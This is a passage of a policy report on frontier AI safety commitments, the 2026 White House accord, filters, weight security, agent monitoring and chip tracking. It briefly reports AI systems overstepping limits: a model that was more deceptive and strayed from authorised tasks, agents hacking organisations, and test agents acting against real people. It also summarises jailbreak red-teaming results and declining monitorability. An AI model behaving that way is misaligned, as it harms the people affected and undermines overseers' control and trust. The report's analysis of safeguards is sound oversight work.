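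Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical and asks how far the company broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, says that specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. His view may be sensible for planning under uncertainty, but it doesn't help people who relied on the earlier text, which did not make the pause depend on what rivals did. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks tolerable.

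Anthropic may already be close to one threshold in the policy. It says it will count AI research as automated if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR's October estimate puts the company at about that speed, but the range is so wide that Anthropic could defend saying it has or hasn't reached the threshold. If it decides that a model has crossed the threshold, it must submit its risk report to at least one independent outside reviewer.

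Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Fortune (2025) reported that it would also consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In that case, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

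OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision has a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry, and leaves political persuasion to the company's terms of service. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic compared the old and new versions, found the structure improved and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the new framework generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the critic concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

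Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In February it added measures against models that deceive their developers, but said its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field did the same. In September it expanded the framework to cover models that manipulate people's beliefs or resist shutdown. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company, where the public would not otherwise learn of a problem.

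All three frameworks now cover internal use and misalignment more fully than they did at first. But the companies have also weakened some promises, mostly those that could have forced them to stop or to hold back a finished product.

### Why it is hard to keep a promise alone

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple mathematical model to analyse this problem as a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

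Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, its rival can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The rival then gets a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The rival has no reason to cut its safety level as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.4 with the same enmity would cut the chance to 20%.

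The original model does not include promises, but they are easy to add. In the table, the lead stays at 0.2, the enmity stays at 0.5, and any team that makes a promise keeps it.

| Promise | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader alone promises 0.5 | Rival | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| Leader alone promises 0.7 | Rival | Just under 0.5 | About 50% |
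| Both promise 0.7 | Leader | 0.7 | 30% |

Anthropic's argument holds in the second row, where a modest promise by one company makes the world less safe. It fails in the third row, where the leader makes a strict promise and loses the race, but the rival can then win with more precautions than the leader would have taken without the promise. In both rows, the leader does worse than if it had made no promise, so it has little reason to make one voluntarily. A shared promise gives the best result by far.

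It also matters whether a conditional promise can raise or lower safety. Anthropic's offer to match a rival's better protections can only raise the level of safety, while OpenAI's clause about rivals allows it to fall. If several developers adopt a clause like OpenAI's, the least careful of them can release the others from their promises.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is a reason to worry about publishing benchmark results, but a weak argument against publishing safety frameworks, from which rivals mainly learn about precautions.

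The model leaves out some reasons for restraint. It assumes that safety only slows a company down, but business customers may refuse to buy an agent that breaks into other people's computers. It also assumes a single winner and one chance of disaster. In practice, developers release a new AI model every few months, so each can see whether the others kept their word last time, and cooperation is easier in a repeated game.

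### The White House accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies made the kind of shared promise that the model supports, but with no way to enforce it. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon had lunch with them but did not sign. Zuckerberg had discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson the week before, at a state dinner for China's president. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he then drafted and circulated the text.

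Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

1. run internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
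3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but the accord has no penalty and originally had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him comparing it to a constitution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he promised on the same day never to stifle the technology. A company that broke the accord therefore had little reason to fear that he would respond with strict rules.

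Some of the signatories already did much of this or had promised to. The European code of practice, for example, commits four of the six to outside evaluation in most cases. The accord may add most at Meta, which refused to sign that code. Having four layers is a strength, because the auditor can still bring the board a problem that engineers overlook. But the first layer calls only for "robust internal controls", and the accord doesn't specify how robust they must be.

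Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and runs its working group on the accord with the national cyber director. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. It has until about February 12, 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

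The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification or "a failure to take responsibility" from companies, but according to a White House account of the first meeting, they did not discuss new laws or rules. It is unclear what they could do to a company that ignored them, other than use the export powers that stopped Fable 5 in June.

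The task force got the companies to accept dates. After a meeting on December 3, the White House published the list that appears in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and its power to stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the result |
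| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the companies' standards will be equally strict |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if it finds a breach |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the roadmaps must cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. By the end of December, the companies must also publish a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter.

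The accord has moved quickly. It went from an idea to signatures in about a week, while SB 53 took about eight months to pass. The accord's end-of-December deadlines come 93 days after the signing, and its last ones 124 days after. SB 53's first duties also began about three months after it was signed. If the companies keep their word, each will have an outside auditor at least a year before Illinois begins to require audits. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the accord doesn't say when the audit must be finished. The most useful addition would be a deadline for the first audit report, say June 30, 2027, and a promise to publish its main findings. It is also unclear whether there are enough qualified and independent auditors.

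Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 commitments had no mechanism for monitoring, a fault the accord corrects. But the accord repeats another fault they found, because it applies the same text to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to companies whose main business is frontier models.

The Justice Department may have created a small consequence for companies that break their accord promises. On the day of the December meeting, it announced guidance that prosecutors will use to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents. Such guidance normally matters only once prosecutors are investigating a possible crime, but a company that had ignored its promises would then be in a worse position.

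### When companies have held back

OpenAI has given up a product for safety, which critics of self-policing sometimes suggest no company will do. On September 28, 2026, the day before the White House lunch, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

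OpenAI gave up a finished product in a highly competitive market because of its own tests, without a public order from any government. This is the best evidence so far that a company's voluntary limits can constrain it. Rugaber and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

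But the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI's agents had been in the news for hacking other organisations, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A model that strays from its authorised tasks is also a bad product, so safety and commercial interest both favoured holding the model back. Those interests may conflict when a model behaves well for customers but could help someone make a weapon. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Deciding not to release a model also does not by itself stop a company from using it internally.

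To meet its own standard on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it has used them since May 2025. The company says its policy pushed it to do this, and that the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge had ever made it give up a model.

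Commitments seem able to get companies to add protections and to delay a flawed product by weeks or months, but no frontier developer has yet kept a commitment that meant falling far behind its rivals.

### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with different results. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical makers' trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. At first it had no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

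Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Membership probably gave poor performers a better reputation without making them change, and critics of AI accords fear that these will do the same for AI companies.

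The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) found that it reduced accidents at members' plants. The difference makes sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By the same logic, AI developers should be better at securing their model weights than at stopping other people from misusing their models.

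American nuclear operators went further after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Within nine months they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the operators together, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account. Unplanned shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s. Government regulation became stricter over the same period, so only part of the improvement is due to INPO.

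Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why the nuclear operators accepted this. Another meltdown anywhere could have closed every reactor in the country, so each company needed the others to be safe. They could also freely share what they knew, because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | White House accord |
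|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | No | Yes, by industry experts | Promised, with no date for completion |
| Cost of poor performance | Little | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs, attention from the regulator | None specified |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Regulator that could close a plant or stop a model | Only in part | Yes | Only through contested export powers |

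INPO also depended on the government to give its warnings force. For years it warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the board a scathing report, and the company's top executives left the following year.

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers could all face strict rules after a disaster caused by one of them. But they compete much harder, and no regulator has the power to shut them down on clear legal grounds. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model from finance, where he once chaired the agency that supervises such bodies.

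If the task force approved an organisation in February 2027, when its 120 days end, that organisation would have less than eleven months before the working deadline. INPO was inspecting plants within its first eleven months, so inspections of AI companies by the end of 2027 are possible. But INPO took more than eight years to get a reluctant member to obey, even with a regulator's support.

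## Building safeguards into models and chips

Government and industry inspectors can only check safeguards that engineers have built. Some safeguards can be built quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic trained and deployed a new filter for Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Others require new chips or buildings and take years.

### Filters on requests and answers

Filters, or classifiers, work alongside the main model. One scores each request for signs of danger before the model answers. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a filter is easier to improve because engineers can replace it without retraining the model.

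Dangerous requests are rare, so a filter must wrongly block only a very small share of harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. If a filter catches 99 of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day, which is 98% of everything it blocks. If it wrongly blocked 1%, it would block about 100,000 harmless requests a day, and customers would soon complain.

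Anthropic has published the most detailed tests. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten, but that version blocked far too many harmless requests to be usable. Anthropic relaxed the filter and opened a week-long public test in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

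Anthropic began using such filters on a commercial model in May 2025, less than four months after publishing the first results. The early filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model. By January 2026 Anthropic had cut this to about 1%, so cost is no longer a good reason for a large developer to go without filters. It had also reduced wrongful blocking to 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent 1,700 hours on the new version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

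Outside experts can still bypass models' safeguards. Davies (2025) leads the red team, which simulates attackers, at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). He reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team had broken every system it tested. For some models, the time the team needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

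The improvement was uneven. Davies's team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so more capable models were not reliably safer. Developers apparently have to work on each kind of misuse separately, and a model well protected against biological misuse may be poorly protected against misuse for hacking.

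By May 2026 safeguards against misuse for hacking had improved too. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Needing six hours of expert work would stop most casual users but not a patient criminal group, and one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace skilled people with computing time, the number of expert hours overstates how safe a filter is.

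The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300. An attacker can choose the least protected of several similarly capable models, so the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol protect the public only against attacks that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are not capable of helping with.

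Developers may not notice when a filter fails, because a successful attack looks like ordinary traffic. They usually learn of the failure from a paid tester, a rival's researchers or a police investigation. They can then often repair the filter within days or weeks, much faster than they could correct any of the hardware measures below.

### Protecting model weights from theft

Filters only work while a model stays on its developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

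| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

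Much of the protection for model weights is ordinary security work, such as limiting who can reach them and requiring two people to approve a transfer. Some of it relies on the files' size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft takes 93 days, and security staff have a much better chance of noticing it.

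Companies say their security is at about level three. When Anthropic began applying its stricter security standard in May 2025, it said the standard should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies but was not meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. xAI said in August 2025 that its security could stop a motivated attacker not working for a state. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels for models with particular abilities, up to level four for some that can automate AI research, but it doesn't show what security the company has built. Outsiders cannot verify any of this from public documents, and most companies disclose little about how they protect their weights.

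Anthropic took about 20 months to put its standard into practice after first describing it in September 2023. The higher levels would take longer. RAND concluded that level five was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The work includes research on hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs and on buildings that leak no signals. A new server chip usually takes two to three years to design, and the data centre has to be ready for it. A company that started in January 2027 would therefore be unlikely to reach level five before 2030, two years after the working deadline.

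No reliable public price exists for level five security. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $40 billion with its chips, so even a 10% increase for the extra security would cost about $4 billion per site. Researchers would also work more slowly on isolated networks, and a company might have to exclude some of its foreign staff. If only one developer adopted these measures, it would fall behind its rivals.

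A security failure may stay hidden for a long time, because a thief has good reason to keep quiet. A state that stole weights for its own use might never reveal it. The leak of Meta's first Llama model in March 2023 was public immediately, because someone posted the model on a public forum. But when a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology, though not its models, the public didn't learn of it until a newspaper reported it in July 2024.

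### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, where anyone can alter it by training the model further. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In 2023 researchers removed most of the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

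Engineers have tried two main ways to make the protection last. One is to simulate attacks during training so that the model resists later changes. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained this way withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining. A few months later, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this method and another, and found that small changes to the test conditions could defeat them. The original tests had therefore shown that the models could resist particular attacks, but not that they could resist slightly different ones.

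Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by removing it from the training text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, some of them at AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. They did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

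This is the most promising result for open-weight models, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a request, so one with a search tool may be much less safe than the test suggests. Frontier models are also far larger and may work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because learning to write and repair software teaches a model much of what an attacker needs.

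A developer must filter the text before training begins, so filtering can protect its next model but cannot fix one it has already published. Developers release a new generation every six to 12 months, so a decision to filter in January 2027 could produce a filtered model before the end of that year. Chinese developers would also have to make this decision, and American officials cannot order them to.

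A developer can at least measure a model's danger before publishing its weights. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy stayed below its threshold for high risk. Such a test adds weeks to a release but is more informative than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests.

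Passing the test will become harder as open-weight models improve. AISI found that their lag in hacking ability had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test its safeguards, so failures are easy to find.

### Monitoring models at work

Monitoring is meant to detect when a model does something its operator did not intend, whereas filters are mostly meant to detect dangerous users. Monitoring matters more as companies let AI agents work for hours on their own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitors may need to detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and strategies. Typically, one AI model reviews another's actions, and often the reasoning text the other model writes as it plans them. The reviewing model can then block an action or alert a person.

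An organisation can tighten the safeguards on its AI tests quickly. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It stopped its riskiest tests and decided to restrict internet access, redesign the tests and monitor them in real time. With help from Britain's cybersecurity agency, it had done enough by October 1 to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The process took less than two months, but AISI had skilled staff and a strong reason to hurry.

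Unlike the other measures, monitoring may work less well next year than it does now. In May 2026 AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, warning that progress in AI could weaken oversight. AISI then tracked the properties relevant to oversight while testing new models before their release. In December its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of these properties were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

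AISI sees many developers' models before release, so this is stronger evidence than one company's account of its own system. It also affects the schedule, because today's monitoring may no longer work at the end of 2027, when agents may have more freedom and their overseers may be able to see less. Monitoring rules should therefore require developers to keep measuring how much misbehaviour their monitors catch, for example by planting known cases and counting how often the monitors find them.

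Developers can slow the decline in oversight by keeping models' reasoning readable. In July 2025 researchers from several leading companies jointly urged developers to consider the effect on monitoring when they choose how to train a model. But a developer that finds a faster method with less readable reasoning will be tempted to use it, and one that refuses while its competitors don't may lose customers. The loss of oversight may go unnoticed until an incident, when investigators find that they can't use the records to explain what the agent did.

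### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Chip safeguards act earlier in the supply chain. The most developed one checks where a chip is, which could help officials find smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel there and back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 150 × t kilometres away.

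Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Singapore, and a server there sends the chip a message and receives its reply 4 milliseconds later. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. It is therefore not in China, because a reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which puts the chip within 400 kilometres.

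A slow reply is much harder to interpret than a fast one. A delay of 20 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Hainan or that the network in Singapore is busy. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so the method can clear an honest owner but can't prove smuggling. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply within one millisecond to rule out China, and few networks are that fast.

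The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. Smugglers who cannot copy the key can still disconnect the chip, but the missing reply gives an inspector a reason to visit.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, judged signal delay less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later compared five kinds of checks. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, explained the results in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Only signal delay and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more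 diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious results.

### What Nvidia has built and Congress would require

Nvidia introduced a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. At first it was optional for data centre operators, and Nvidia offered it mainly to monitor power use, heat and faulty parts. It became generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It uses signal delay and server data to judge whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)).

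On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, a small share of the total, since Nvidia had sold about four million chips of its Hopper generation alone by late 2025. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* notes that the tool can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That excludes Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, which smugglers have often bought.

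The Chip Security Act, part of the annual defence bill, would make such checks a legal duty. As introduced in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the first requirements, according to Legis1. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August allowed a year, as did the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. If the president signs that version at the end of December 2026, the duty could start as late as the end of December 2027, which is the working deadline.

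Under the March text, the department could accept inspections or company statements in place of signal checks. Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler who knew the date could borrow chips for the day. The duty would also apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so a chip that has been in a foreign data centre since 2024 and stays there would not need a check.

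The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer, says Nvidia staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the report. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports his account, at least for newer chips.

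The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on the H100. It objects that the trade associations want proof at global scale before any deployment, which nobody could provide without deploying the checks. Opponents have a better argument about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that hackers could attack the added software. That risk is a good reason to keep the check simple and let outside experts examine it. It is a stronger argument against a mechanism that can switch chips off, because an attacker who gained control of one could shut down a hospital's computers.

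### Mechanisms that need new chips

Some proposals would do more than track a chip's location. Foster has suggested that chips should not start without a valid export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Other designs would slow a chip down unless its owner regularly renewed a permit. Others would limit how many chips can work together, so that a buyer could run finished models but not train a large one. A chip could also keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs, which would let inspectors check whether a run had crossed a compute threshold without relying on the developer's figures.

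These mechanisms are mostly at the research stage. Nvidia assures customers that its chips contain no kill switches or hardware tracking (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*), and foreign buyers might turn to other suppliers if it added them. A secure mechanism would probably have to be part of the chip's design. If engineers began in January 2027 and took three years, the first chips with such a mechanism would go on sale in 2030.

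Older chips without the mechanism would still be in use, since large cloud companies usually expect a server to last five or six years. But the older chips' share of the world's computing power would fall faster than they were retired, because the total keeps growing. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips doubles about every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism, the older chips' share after t months would be 2^(−t/10), even if nobody retired any.

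| Time after protected chips go on sale | Share of computing power without the mechanism |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 44% |
| 2 years | 19% |
| 3 years | 8% |

Most computing power would have the mechanism by early 2031, and about 92% by early 2033. The remaining 8% would still be far more chips than a company needs to train one frontier model. Protection against a single dangerous training run would therefore not be complete until the old chips are out of use, which could take until 2035. A software update could add location checks to many existing chips within about a year, but only if their owners installed it.

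### Which measures have to wait for a mandate

Technical measures are attractive partly because a company can adopt them without a vote in Congress. The record supports this for some of them.

| Measure | Time | Why it happened |
|---|---|---|
| New filter for Fable 5 | 18 days | Anthropic could not offer the model until officials were satisfied |
| Real-time monitoring at AISI | Less than 2 months | The institute had stopped its riskiest tests until it was ready |
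| Anthropic's first filters, from published test to use | Less than 4 months | The company's own safety framework |
| Nvidia's location tool, from launch to partial requirement | About a year | Customers wanted the other functions; Congress was pressing the company |
| Anthropic's stricter weight security | 20 months | The company's own safety framework |
| Legal duty to verify chip locations | About 31 months, if the defence bill passes and officials take the full year | A mandate |

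The safeguards built fastest had an owner who lost something every day until the work was finished. Self-interest can also produce a safeguard without outside pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* notes that Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft. Google would bear the loss if a chip disappeared. Nvidia has already been paid by the time someone smuggles a chip, so it gains much less from knowing where the chip went. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

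But even the fast cases often involved politics. A government order made the Fable filter urgent, and Nvidia tightened its location rules three days before its chief executive appeared before the Senate. Politics can also slow engineering, as when the chip bill's deadline grew from 180 days to a year while the technology was improving. Companies also need government help to reach the highest level of weight security.

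Biological filters are a harder case because the public gets most of the benefit, while the developer pays for the computing and annoys some of its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI use strong filters anyway. In July 2026, the safeguards on models from two other large developers could be defeated for less than $300, 14 months after Anthropic had shown that such filters could work in a commercial product. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard contains only defences that at least one developer already uses, so a legislature could adopt it without waiting for more research, and slower companies could copy their competitors' defences.

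## Staffing the enforcer, finding breaches and setting penalties

A legislature could turn FAR.AI's minimum standard into law, but someone would then have to notice when a developer ignored it. Working through an imagined breach can help show whether a rule is enforceable. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, then release the model without finishing the tests. The questions are then who would notice, whether that person could get the test records and understand them, what the enforcer could do, and whether that would cost the company more than the tests.

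California's SB 53 is weak at finding breaches. The developer writes its own report on the model, and no official visits to check the report against the records. ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Once he suspects a breach, he can demand documents and sue.

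### Who has the staff, and who has the power

The figures in the table are the latest available for each body, and some are approximate. "Time to build" ends with the first published model tests for the two testing institutes and with the first enforcement powers for the EU. For the states, it runs from signature to the first duties.

| Body | Staff | Budget | Technical skill | Access to models | Legal power | Time to build |
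|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | About 600 (2025) | $235 million (fiscal 2026) | Strong on chips, weak on models | None of its own | Licences, fines, referral to prosecutors | Decades old |
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen (2025) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | High | By agreement | None | 12 months, to November 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million a year (2025) | High | By agreement | None | 13 months, to May 2024 |
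| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | €46.5 million at its start (2024) | Moderate; 38 people work on safety | Can demand it | Fines, withdrawal from the EU market | 30 months, to August 2026 |
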